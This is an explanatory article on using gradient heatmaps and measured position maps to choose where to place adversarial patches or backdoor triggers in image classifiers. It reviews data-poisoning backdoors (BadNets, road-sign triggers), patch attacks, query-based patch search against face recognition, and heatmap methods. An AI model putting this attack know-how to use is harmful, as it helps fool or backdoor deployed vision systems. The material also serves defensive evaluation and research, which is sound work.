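# Using gradient heatmaps to choose where to place a trigger or patch in an image

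## Background on patches, triggers and heatmaps

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label for it, such as "banana" or "stop sign". Pasting a small square of well-chosen pixels into the picture can change that label, even though a person would still name the same object. Most research on such squares concerns what they should look like. A separate question is where in the image a given square changes the model's answer most, and whether that position can be predicted without trying every one.

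Trying every position is possible but takes a lot of computation. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, they centred the square on every second pixel, giving a 112 by 112 grid of 12,544 positions. Testing ten different squares at three sizes at every position on 50,000 photographs would take about 19 billion placements, and they ran somewhat more than 100 million. This kind of search produces a measured position map, which records the attack's actual effect at each position.

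A heatmap uses a model to score each region of an image. The score is meant to measure how much that region matters to the model's output. If the highest-scoring region were also the one where a patch or trigger is most effective, a single heatmap could replace thousands of trial placements.

Such a shortcut is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Kimhi and colleagues point out that most evaluations put the square in one fixed place, such as the centre or a corner, and so can miss the spot where a model is weakest.

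### How a classifier reaches its answer

A classifier turns the pixel values of an image into one number per class, called the class score. A final step called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the largest number is the model's answer, and that number is the model's confidence in it.

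The loss measures how far this output is from the correct label. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct class, which is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions of numbers that define its calculation, to lower the total loss over a set of labelled images. An attacker can use the same method but keep the weights fixed and change pixels to raise the loss.

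Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) are one of the two main families of image model. Each unit in a CNN layer takes its input from a small neighbourhood of the layer before, and the network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position. Early layers respond to edges and areas of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes. For example, a digit recogniser used in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Two rounds of filtering and averaging reduce the image to a grid of 4 by 4 cells, each of which summarises a region of 16 by 16 pixels, and two further layers combine all the cells into ten class scores.

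Because the filters are the same everywhere, a pasted square produces much the same local features wherever it sits. Its position determines which part of the picture it hides and which features surround it. The location on the grid can also matter in a network like this digit recogniser, whose last layers have separate weights for every grid cell.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which first cuts an image into a grid of squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 squares. These are usually called "patches", but "squares" avoids confusion with adversarial patches. The model converts each square into a list of numbers and adds a second list that encodes its place in the grid. It also puts one extra item at the front of the sequence and later computes its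 answer from that item.

The model then applies attention. For each item in the sequence, it computes weights over all the items and replaces the item's content with the weighted sum of theirs. It repeats this in every layer. Opposite corners of a picture can therefore influence each other from the first layer of a ViT, whereas a CNN needs many layers before they can. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some parts of a ViT's lowest layers do draw on most of the image. The grid also introduces a small effect of position. A pasted square of 16 by 16 pixels that lines up with the grid covers exactly one of the 196 squares, but if it is shifted by eight pixels in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four squares.

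### Pasting a square into an image

Write x for the original image, t for the content of the pasted square, and M for a mask: a grid of the same size as the image that holds 1 at every pixel the square covers and 0 everywhere else. The altered image is

x′ = x(1 − M) + tM

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where M is 0 the original pixel survives, and where M is 1 the new content replaces it completely. The mask fixes position and shape, and t fixes what the square looks like. Moving the square means shifting the ones in M (and the content along with them) and changing nothing else, so one can study position with the content held constant.

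Many attacks on image models add a faint pattern to the whole picture instead of replacing part of it. The classic form is x′ = x + δ, where no pixel of δ may exceed some small limit, so that a person hardly notices the change. Another form blends a second image into the first at low opacity. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) compares blending with an "accessory" that covers one region, such as a pair of glasses on a face. It finds blending less practical in the physical world, because the attacker would have to alter the entire image at test time.

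Pasting and blending both fit the formula x′ = x(1 − αM) + αtM, where x is the image, t is the trigger, M is the mask and α is the opacity. Pasting uses α = 1 and a small mask, while blending uses a small α and a mask that covers the whole image. The same work also tests a mixture, with a faint accessory (α = 0.2) in the training images and a solid one at test time. When the pattern covers the whole image, there is no location to choose.

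### A finished model and a model in training

The formula describes two attacks, adversarial patches and backdoors, that differ in most other ways. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker alters at test time to make a trained model err. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model, and a trigger is the input pattern that activates it.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made the first patch that works on any scene. They kept the weights of trained ImageNet classifiers fixed and adjusted the patch's pixels step by step to raise the average log confidence in a chosen class, "toaster", over random photographs and random positions, rotations and sizes of the patch. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier labels a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. Placing the printed patch beside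 the banana changes the label to "toaster", with 99% confidence, and raises the loss on the correct label from 0.03 to more than 4. A plain picture of a toaster, used as a control, was far less effective than the optimised patch.

Brown and colleagues concluded that their patch fools classifiers regardless of its location. They trained it to do so by optimizing its average performance across locations. But their success rates are also averages, taken over 400 test images with the patch placed at random, so they can hide large differences between locations.

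The backdoor experiments of Gu and colleagues date from the same year. They added copies of handwritten digit images to the training set, each with a false label and a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner. After training on the mixture, the network's error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean images. When the single bright pixel was present, the network almost always gave the attacker's label. For each of the 90 combinations of true digit and false label, it failed to do so on at most 0.09% of images. They picked the corner because it is always dark in the clean images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

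Their second experiment used road signs, and the trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detectors misclassified more than 90% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The trigger always sat at the bottom of the sign and scaled with it, so its position in the photograph depended on where the sign was. A backdoored detector also classified a real stop sign with a real Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

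In symbols, with F for the model, θ for its weights and L for the loss, the person placing a patch looks for

the M (and perhaps the t) that maximises L(F(x′; θ), y), with θ fixed,

where y is the correct label. Someone planting a trigger fixes M and t first and leaves the rest to training, which looks for

the θ that minimises the sum of L(F(x; θ), y) over clean images plus the sum of L(F(x′; θ), y′) over poisoned ones,

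where y′ is the label the attacker has attached. The second sum rewards the model for responding to this pattern as the poisoned images show it. Gu and colleagues could see the result inside their digit network, whose first layer had acquired filters dedicated to the trigger.

Position therefore matters differently for patches and triggers. A patch has to work on a model that is already trained, so a map of that model's weak spots would be directly useful. With a trigger, training itself can make a position effective, even a dark corner that a clean model has no reason to respond to. Whether some corners are harder to train than others depends on how the model learns, and a heatmap of a clean model gives only indirect evidence about that.

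### Who controls what

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by what the attacker controls. An adversarial patch requires control of only the test input. The taxonomy describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both training and test data, which is true of backdoors planted through the data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists attackers who plant backdoors by editing the weights of a finished model or flipping single bits in the memory of the machine that runs it.

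A backdoor trigger can be planted by a data supplier or a model supplier. A data supplier adds poisoned images to a dataset that someone else will train on. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, assume such an attacker, who can change a small part of the training set and its labels but knows neither the model nor the training method. A model supplier trains the model and delivers it. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, a customer outsources the training and checks only whether the delivered model is accurate enough on held-out images. In both cases, someone must still present the trigger at test time. If that person is not the supplier, they need to know the pattern and where it appeared in the poisoned images.

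| | Adversarial patch | Trigger, data supplier | Trigger, model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control before deployment | none | some training images, often their labels | training data, method and weights |
| Control at test time | content and position of the patch | the trigger in the input | the trigger in the input |
| State of the model when the attacker picks a position | finished | not yet trained, often unknown | in the attacker's hands |

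What an attacker knows about the model is separate from what the attacker controls. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each pixel. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs, which may be labels with confidence scores or labels alone. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which makes 12,544 trials for the position alone seem excessive.

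The heatmaps available to an attacker depend on these distinctions. A gradient heatmap of the target model requires white-box access. An attacker who can only query the model can still cover each region of the image in turn and record how the confidence changes. A data supplier cannot examine the target model because it has not been trained yet. They must compute any heatmap on a substitute and hope that the result carries over. Transfer between models does happen. Brown and colleagues also trained a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth that was not used in training.

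### How researchers score an attack

Attack success rate (ASR) can be targeted or untargeted. Targeted ASR is the share of attacked images for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, while untargeted ASR is the share for which it gives any wrong answer. Untargeted success is easier to achieve, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

An untargeted ASR also depends on which images it includes. A classifier that is right on 80% of clean images misclassifies the other 20% without any attack, and including those images would attribute these errors to the patch. Kimhi and colleagues therefore count only images that the model classifies correctly without the patch.

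The equivalent precaution for backdoors is to also report the rate without the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take in both images and text, reports both rates. After training with a BadNets-style image trigger, one model followed harmful instructions in 32.3% of cases with the trigger and 26.1% without it, so the trigger accounts for about six of the 32.3 percentage points.

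Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without a patch or trigger. An adversarial patch cannot affect it, because the patch doesn't change the model. For a backdoor, clean accuracy measures how well the attack is hidden, because a model that does badly on ordinary images would fail the customer's check. Backdoored models often pass this check easily. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) poisoned several simple classifiers on two sets of small greyscale images. The ASR was between 96.7% and 100% in every condition, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

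The poison ratio is the share of training images that carry the trigger. A higher ratio makes the backdoor easier to train in but easier to notice. Papers calculate the ratio slightly differently. Abad and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images by the size of the original training set, while *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on a backdoor defence, divides it by the total number of clean and poisoned images. If an attacker adds 6,000 poisoned copies to 60,000 clean images, the first method gives 10% and the second 9.1%. The difference hardly matters at small ratios, but with 30,000 copies the two methods give 50% and 33%.

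## How much position changes the effect of a patch

The most detailed measured position maps are in PatchMap, the dataset that Kimhi and colleagues released in 2025. They wanted only position and size to vary, so they used ten patches that Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) had published in *ImageNet-Patch*. Each patch is a 50-by-50-pixel square that pushes classifiers towards one class, such as "plate" or "electric guitar".

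Pintor and colleagues optimised every patch on three networks at once: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. At each step they rotated the patch a little and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre of the image. The patches therefore tolerate changes of position by design. The effect of a patch optimised for a single spot would probably vary more with position than the effects measured in PatchMap do.

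Kimhi and colleagues pasted the patches at three sizes, 50, 25 and 10 pixels wide, which cover about 5%, 1.25% and 0.2% of the image. They attacked ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN. Their preprint describes testing all ten patches on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, but the journal version of December 2025 describes testing only two, "Plate" and "Guitar", on 2,000 images. They chose these two for the published maps by trying all ten patches on 50 images and keeping the two that most often fooled the model at some position.

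In the same small trial, the results from a grid of every second pixel matched those from a grid of every pixel. Kimhi and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-50's first layer, which moves its filters two pixels at a time.

### Counting success over many positions

All the figures here are for untargeted attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) at a position is the share of correctly classified images for which placing the patch there changes the model's answer.

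Two other measures start from the single image. For image i, let f_i be the fraction of positions at which the patch changes the answer. Then

- the ASR at some position is the share of images with f_i > 0,
- ASR_q is the share of images with f_i > q, where q is a number between 0 and 1.

The average of f_i over all images is the ASR at a random position. It also equals the area under the ASR_q curve from q = 0 to q = 1.

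The 50-pixel Plate patch on ResNet-50 has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.84 if it only has to work at one position in the image, and 0.39 at a random position. The ratio of the two suggests that, on images where the patch works at all, it works at nearly half of positions on average. The Guitar patch depends more on position, with an ASR of 0.94 at some position and 0.32 at a random one. Guitar fools the model on more images than Plate if the patch has to work at up to about 40% of positions, and on fewer images if it has to work at more positions than that.

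Shrinking the patch lowers the ASR at a random position much more than the ASR at some position. When Plate shrinks from 50 to 25 pixels, the ASR at a random position falls from 0.39 to 0.19, while the ASR at some position falls only from 0.84 to 0.79. At 10 pixels, Plate covers one five-hundredth of the image, and its ASR at some position is still 0.69.

Success rates like 0.69 and 0.84 overstate how well the attack works, because they count an image as a success if any one of thousands of positions works. Suppose each position had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the answer, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success over 12,544 positions would be 1 − 0.9999^12,544, or about 71%. Real positions aren't independent, since neighbouring squares overlap almost completely, so the true inflation is smaller than this. But some photographs lie so close to the boundary between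 two similar classes that a small disturbance in the right spot is enough to change the answer.

The attacker also has to find the position, which differs from photograph to photograph. Someone who has the digital image and can run the model thousands of times can do that, so 0.84 is a realistic figure for them. Someone who sticks a printed patch on an object can't place it to the pixel, and the alignment changes whenever the camera moves, so they need a patch that works across a range of neighbouring positions. ASR_q comes closer to measuring this, although it counts successful positions whether or not they are next to each other.

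### Placing the patch where the object is

Kimhi and colleagues also propose a way to choose a position without trying any. It relies on a semantic segmentation model, which assigns each pixel of an image to a class such as "dog", "car" or "background". Write b(p) for this model's confidence that pixel p is background. The object score of the pixel is then

S(p) = 1 − b(p).

For each possible position, the rule sums S over the pixels the patch would cover, then picks the position with the largest total. The attacker needs no gradients from the target model and sends it no queries. In the published peer-review record, Kimhi and colleagues estimate that the segmentation step adds about 40% to the running time.

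The table compares this rule with random placement and the best position, all on ResNet-50. The last column is the share of the gap between random and best that the rule recovers.

| Patch and size | Random position | Segmentation rule | Some position | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 pixels | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 16% |
| Plate, 25 pixels | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 3% |
| Guitar, 50 pixels | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 6% |
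| Guitar, 25 pixels | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5% |

At best, the rule gains 0.07 of a possible 0.45, about a sixth. The percentages are rough because the ASR at some position comes from the PatchMap sweep, while the other columns come from a separate run on the validation images. The journal version also reports 0.84 and 0.94 for both the 50-image trial and the main sweep, so it is unclear how many images these two figures are based on.

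The gain is small partly because the rule treats all parts of an object alike. Kimhi and colleagues compared the segmentation scores with the measured maps and found that most of the worst positions lie on the object, but much of the object is not especially vulnerable. On a dog, for example, the head matters more than the rest. If the dog is much larger than the patch, every position well inside its outline gets nearly the same total, so tiny differences in the segmentation model's confidence determine whether the patch goes on the head or the flank.

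The rule does beat random placement on every model they tested. These are the results for the 50-pixel Plate patch, where "fixed" means the best of four preset offsets from the centre of the image:

| Model | Fixed | Random | Segmentation rule | Gain of the rule over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 6 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 7 points |
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 7 points |
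| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 6 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 3 points |

ResNet-18 has the highest rates, but it was also one of the three networks on which Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches. Its row shows something close to a white-box attack, while the other rows show transfer to models that were not used in the optimisation.

In adversarial training, the training set includes images altered to fool the model. Training against patches at their worst positions is a separate defence. Adversarial training helps somewhat here, but with the segmentation rule the patch fools the adversarially trained ResNet-50 as often (0.39) as a randomly placed patch fools the ordinary one. On the adversarially trained model, the rule adds 3 points for Plate and 6 for Guitar. The journal version also tests CLIP, a model that learned to match images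 with captions, and finds that the rule raises the ASR from 0.44 to 0.47.

The fixed positions do worse than random ones on all five models. This is odd if the patch's effect depends on covering the object, because the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the middle. Kimhi and colleagues don't explain the result.

Some of their headline claims don't match their tables. They report an average gain over random placement of 8 percentage points on the four ordinary models, but the gains for Plate in the table above average 6.5. The journal version revises the EfficientNet row, which lowers the average to 6. It prints a mean improvement of 5.2 points beside the table, but its text still gives 8. The tables do support the claimed 13-point gain over the fixed positions. They also write that a 10-pixel patch covers "barely 2%" of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%.

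A more serious problem is that the confidence figures are inconsistent. Kimhi and colleagues report that the 50-pixel Plate patch lowers ResNet-50's confidence in the correct class by 0.62 on average at the worst position for each image, but their later table gives 0.63 for random positions and 0.69 for the segmentation rule. No position can do more damage than the worst one, so the two tables must use different images or different definitions. The ASR figures don't have this inconsistency, so they are safer to use.

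Random and fixed placement are also weak baselines. A reviewer asked Kimhi and colleagues for a comparison with placement by a gradient heatmap, but they declined, partly because such a heatmap requires the model's weights. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) includes that comparison for traffic signs, where heatmap placement beat both random and central positions.

### Hiding the object or misleading the model

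A patch can cause an error by hiding the part of the object that the model relies on, and a blank piece of paper could do this just as well. It can also mislead the model by adding strong features of another class, which may work even from an empty corner of the image. If the patch works by hiding, a map of its effect by position should peak on the object's distinctive parts and show almost no effect elsewhere. The map should be flatter for a patch that misleads the model with added features.

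Kimhi and colleagues suggest that a patch placed where the segmentation model detects no object acts as an additional object and doesn't change the original one. They add that covering some parts of the object has no more effect than placing the patch beside it.

Repeating the sweep with a plain grey square of the same size, and subtracting its map from the patch's map, would show how much the patch's content adds at each position. Kimhi and colleagues ran no such control, so their maps can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of covering part of the image. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already used a plain white square to measure the effect of obstruction on an object detector.

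*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, compares optimised patches with black squares and squares of random noise. On the background, the black and noise squares had no effect. On the object, black squares had some effect, but optimised patches were always more effective. Covering part of the object therefore causes some errors, but this effect is limited and depends on position much more than the effect of misleading content does.

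Pintor and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the PatchMap patches through targeted success rates, which measure how often a model predicts the patch's own class. They placed all ten patches at random positions and also measured the loss of accuracy. On ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 28.9%, and the model assigned 43.1% of all images to the patch's class. On MobileNet, which was not one of the three networks used to make the patches, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 54.1%, but the model assigned only 1.7% of images to that class. Three adversarially trained networks lost between 13 and 15.5 points of accuracy, with targeted success of 0.5% or less.

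So on models that the patches were not made for, most errors are not the ones the patch was designed to cause. We would expect this if many of the errors happened because the patch hid part of the image, but it isn't proof, since the patch's content can also push an image into some third class. The content clearly influences these models to some degree. On GoogLeNet, another network outside the original three, the patch's class came first on 9% of images but was among the top five on 33%. PatchMap stores the predicted class at every position, so anyone could use it to check whether predictions of "plate" are spread more evenly over the image than other errors.

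### Patches that stay off the object

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, had already shown that a patch can work without covering the main object. They attacked Inception v3, a CNN, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, which covered about 2% of each 299-pixel-wide image. In their first experiment, they optimised a separate patch for each combination of image, target class and position, and placed the patches near the corners to avoid the main object. About three quarters of the attempts produced the target class with at least 90% confidence.

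Those patches were so sensitive to position that moving one by a single pixel restored the original answer with high confidence. Karmon and colleagues then optimised patches over random images and positions, much as Brown and colleagues had done, and the sensitivity largely disappeared. They pasted 14 such patches at every second pixel of 100 test images, an early version of the PatchMap sweep. On average, the model gave the target class at least 90% confidence at 83% of positions and no longer predicted the original class at 97%.

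These patches had an unrealistic advantage because their pixel values could go beyond the range an image file can store. With valid pixel values, the patches produced the target class on 74.1% of images and some wrong answer on 78.9%. That is still about twice the rate of PatchMap's Plate patch at a random position, with less than half the relative area, probably because Karmon and colleagues optimised their patches on the model they attacked, whereas the PatchMap patches had to transfer to ResNet-50.

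Position matters less when a patch's content is strong and its maker has prepared it for many positions. In these experiments, content can make a larger difference than position. The "baseball" patch made by Karmon and colleagues succeeded on more than 90% of images from most classes, while their "volcano" patch usually stayed below 25%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small square can more easily imitate a class with distinctive local texture than a class that depends on overall shape.

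### Searching for a position by trial

An attacker who can query a model can try a few positions, see how the model's confidence changes, and concentrate on the promising areas instead of testing the whole grid. Several methods search over the patch's position and content together. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes one that attacks face recognition systems, which match a photograph to one of 5,752 people.

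The effect of a patch's content depends on where the patch is placed. Wei and colleagues first optimised patches at fixed positions on 1,000 faces and found that the content came to resemble the nearest facial feature. A patch beside an eye, for example, came to look like a differently shaped eye. When they then moved each finished patch to every permitted position on the face, it worked only close to its original position. Choosing the content first and the position afterwards would therefore miss most of the good combinations.

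Their method searches for both at once:

1. A small neural network takes in the face and outputs a probability for each position, along with a few settings that control how the patch is made.
2. The attacker draws five combinations of position and settings from these probabilities.
3. For each combination, the attacker computes the patch's pixels from the gradients of substitute models, whose weights are available.
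4. The attacker submits the five altered faces to the target system and records how far each one lowers its confidence in the right person.
5. The small network's weights change so that successful choices become more probable, and the cycle repeats until the system names the wrong person or 50 rounds have passed.

Against FaceNet, one of the recognition systems, this gave an untargeted ASR of 96.7% with an average of 11 queries. A method that moved a sticker without changing its content reached 48.8% with 408 queries. One that fixed the position and estimated the best content from queries alone reached 65.8% with 1,972. PatchAttack, which also varies both position and content but draws the content from a prepared set of textures, reached 94.5% but needed 1,204 queries.

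The figure of 11 depends heavily on the substitute models, because most of the optimisation runs on them without querying the target. With three substitutes, the ASR against another system, ArcFace50, was 72.1% at 27 queries. With FaceNet as the only substitute, it dropped to 16.9%. Against a commercial service, the ASR was 52.2% at 46 queries with four substitutes. The query counts exclude failed attacks.

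Wei and colleagues never let a patch cover the eyes, nose or mouth, because that could alert software that checks for a live face. Position still mattered. Depending on the system, between 43% and 58% of the patches ended up between the eyebrows, close to the excluded features. Covering those features can't explain this preference, and an object mask like the one in PatchMap's segmentation rule would not predict it, since the whole face counts as object. The finished patches also needed fairly accurate placement. Shifting them by two pixels made almost no difference, but shifting them by five lowered the ASR from 96.7% to 79.2% on FaceNet and from 72.1% to 53.1% on ArcFace50.

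## What a gradient heatmap measures

An attacker who has a model's weights can estimate the effect of a patch at every position without trying any of them. The estimate comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, called the input gradient. It is accurate for tiny changes to an image, but a patch is a large change, so the estimate can be badly wrong.

### From the gradient to a position

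Write g_i for the gradient at pixel i and d_i for a small change to that pixel. The loss then changes by approximately the sum of the products:

L(x + d) − L(x) ≈ Σ g_i d_i

If the attacker may alter only a window W of the image, d_i is zero everywhere else, and only the gradients inside W count. The gain available in W depends on what the attacker can do to its pixels:

- **Each pixel may change by at most ε.** The best change is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. The loss rises by ε Σ|g_i|, summed over W.
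- **The whole change has a Euclidean size of at most ε.** This size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The best change is proportional to the gradient, and the loss rises by ε √(Σ g_i²), which is ε times the Euclidean norm of the gradient in W.
- **The patch has fixed content t.** The change at each pixel is t_i − x_i, so the loss changes by Σ g_i (t_i − x_i).

The formulas for free changes use only the size of the gradient. When the patch's content is fixed, the sign of the gradient and the pixels under the patch also matter. The result can be negative, meaning the patch would make the model more confident in the right answer.

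An attacker who designs the patch for its position can choose any valid pixel values. If these run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the linear estimate is highest when each patch pixel is 1 where the gradient g_i is positive and 0 where it is negative. The estimated gain is then the sum, over the pixels i in the patch area W, of the larger of g_i (1 − x_i) and −g_i x_i, where x_i is the original pixel value.

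One gradient calculation is enough to score every position:

1. Run the model on the image and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the layers with the chain rule. This backward pass gives the gradient for all pixels at once.
3. Convert the gradient into a score per pixel, such as |g_i| for a free change with a limit per pixel.
4. Slide a window of the patch's size over the image, add up the scores inside it at each position, and pick the position with the highest total.

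A 50-pixel window fits into a 224-pixel image at 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions. Step 4 still takes little compute, because a table of running totals gives the sum for any window from four entries. When the patch content is fixed, the sum splits into Σ g_i t_i − Σ g_i x_i. Running totals are again enough to compute the second part. The first part is a filtering operation like those in a CNN, with the patch as the filter and the gradient as the image.

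A small example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Windows A and B each have two pixels:

| | Window A | Window B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Pixel values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Gain from a free change of up to 0.1 per pixel | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Gain from a free change of Euclidean size 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Gain from an all-white patch | 0 | 0.48 |
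| Gain from an all-black patch | 0 | −0.12 |
| Gain from the best valid patch | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Region A has the larger gradients, so it is the better place for a small change when each pixel can be changed freely. In A, an all-white patch raises both pixels by the same amount, and the two effects cancel. In region B, both pixels are dark and both gradients are positive, so the white patch gains 0.8 × 0.3 from each pixel, or 0.48 in total. A patch designed for A, with one white and one black pixel, gains slightly more than any patch could in B.

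The best position therefore depends on the patch's content. An attacker can't use a heatmap of |g_i| alone to decide where to put a patch they have already printed. Wei and colleagues' face recognition patches showed the same dependence, working only near the spot where their content had been optimised.

### What the other heatmaps measure

Most heatmaps were invented to explain a model's answers, and they measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a simple model in which two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow to a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Suppose x₁ is 1,000 and x₂ is 20. The total is more sensitive to the second investment, because adding one unit to it raises the total by 10, compared with 1.05 for the first. But removing the first investment would lower the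 total by 1,050, while removing the second would lower it by only 200.

The input gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to a small change in the input. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) confirms this in a regression model, where the gradient gave variables with the same linear effect a value close to one, regardless of how much each contributed to the prediction. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gave similar values.

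**Grad-CAM** measures where an image contains features that support a chosen class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for CNNs. It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records how strongly one learned feature is present in each cell of a coarse grid:

1. Run the model and keep the feature maps A^k, where k numbers the features.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score z_c with respect to every cell of every feature map.
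3. Average each feature's gradient over all Z cells to get its weight: α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂z_c/∂A^k_ij.
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero: heatmap = ReLU(Σ α_k A^k).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it to drop regions that count against the class, which often belong to another object. The averaging in step 3 discards information about where a change would help most. The map has high values where useful features are already present, and an empty corner gets a value near zero even if a patch there would be very effective.

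**Integrated gradients** divide the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on a baseline, usually a black image, among the pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fade the baseline x° into the image x in small steps, compute the gradient at each step, and average. Pixel i then gets the value

(x_i − x°_i) × (average of ∂F/∂x_i along the path),

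where F is the model's output for the class. The values of all pixels add up exactly to F(x) − F(x°). This takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. With the patched image as the endpoint instead of a black one, the same method would give the exact effect of a patch, but simply running the model on the patched image gives that number in one go.

**Attention maps** show which parts of an image a vision transformer draws on. The simplest kind takes the weights that the extra item, from which the model computes its answer, assigns to the image squares in the last layer. Attention rollout also follows the earlier layers. With A_l for the attention weights in layer l (averaged over the parallel attention calculations that a layer runs) and I for the identity matrix, which represents each item keeping its own content, it computes

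R_l = ½ (A_l + I) R_{l−1}, starting from R_0 = I.

The heatmap is the extra item's row in the final R. It has one value per square, which estimates how much of that square's content reaches the answer. It doesn't measure whether that content raises or lowers any class's score.

**Masking maps** measure removal directly. The oldest method, occlusion, slides a grey square over the image and records

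z_c(x) − z_c(x with the square in place)

at each position. RISE, a newer method, covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives each region the average score of the masks that leave it visible. Both also work for a black-box attacker who sees confidence scores.

An occlusion map measures the effect of placing a plain grey patch at each position in the image. It doesn't rely on a linear estimate, but it applies only to grey patches of that size. Ancona and colleagues show that larger grey squares change the map considerably, and that it concentrated on the main subject only with the larger ones. They also show that the effect of setting a single pixel to zero equals the pixel's value times its average gradient on the way to zero, which links masking to gradients.

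*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) timed these methods on eight image models. The table gives each method's average time per image, but attention rollout ran on only one of the eight models.

| Heatmap | What it measures | Tied to a class? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | effect of a tiny change to each pixel | yes | 32 ms |
| Grad-CAM | where features that support a class are present | yes | 27 ms |
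| Integrated gradients | each pixel's share of the difference from a baseline | yes | 480 ms |
| Attention rollout | how much each square feeds into the answer | no | 41 ms |
| RISE | average score when a region is visible | yes | 670 ms |
| Occlusion | effect of covering each region | yes | 11,011 ms |

### Maps for the true class and for the target class

Untargeted and targeted attacks need different maps. With y for the true class and p_c for the model's confidence in class c, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p_y, works out as

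g = Σ p_c (∇z_c − ∇z_y),

where the sum runs over all classes and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. Each rival class counts in proportion to the confidence it already has. On a photograph of a beagle, the map will mostly show where a small change would turn the beagle into a similar breed. An attacker who wants "toaster" needs the gradient of z_toaster − z_beagle, which may be largest somewhere else.

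Grad-CAM maps depend heavily on the choice of class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the "cat" map covered only the cat and the "dog" map only the dog. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, were almost the same for both classes.

Networks such as ResNet-50 average each of their last feature maps over all grid cells and compute every class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Each class score is therefore a sum of contributions from individual cells. Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM recovers these weights in such networks. Before its negative values are set to zero, the Grad-CAM map therefore shows how much each cell contributes to the class score, up to a constant factor.

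Suppose a patch produces the same features wherever it sits and affects only the cells it covers. Its contribution to each class score is then the same at every position, and only the contribution it removes varies. To make the target class win, the attacker should cover the cells where the true-class map exceeds the target-class map by the most. The attacker should avoid covering cells with high values in the target-class map, because those cells already raise the target class's score.

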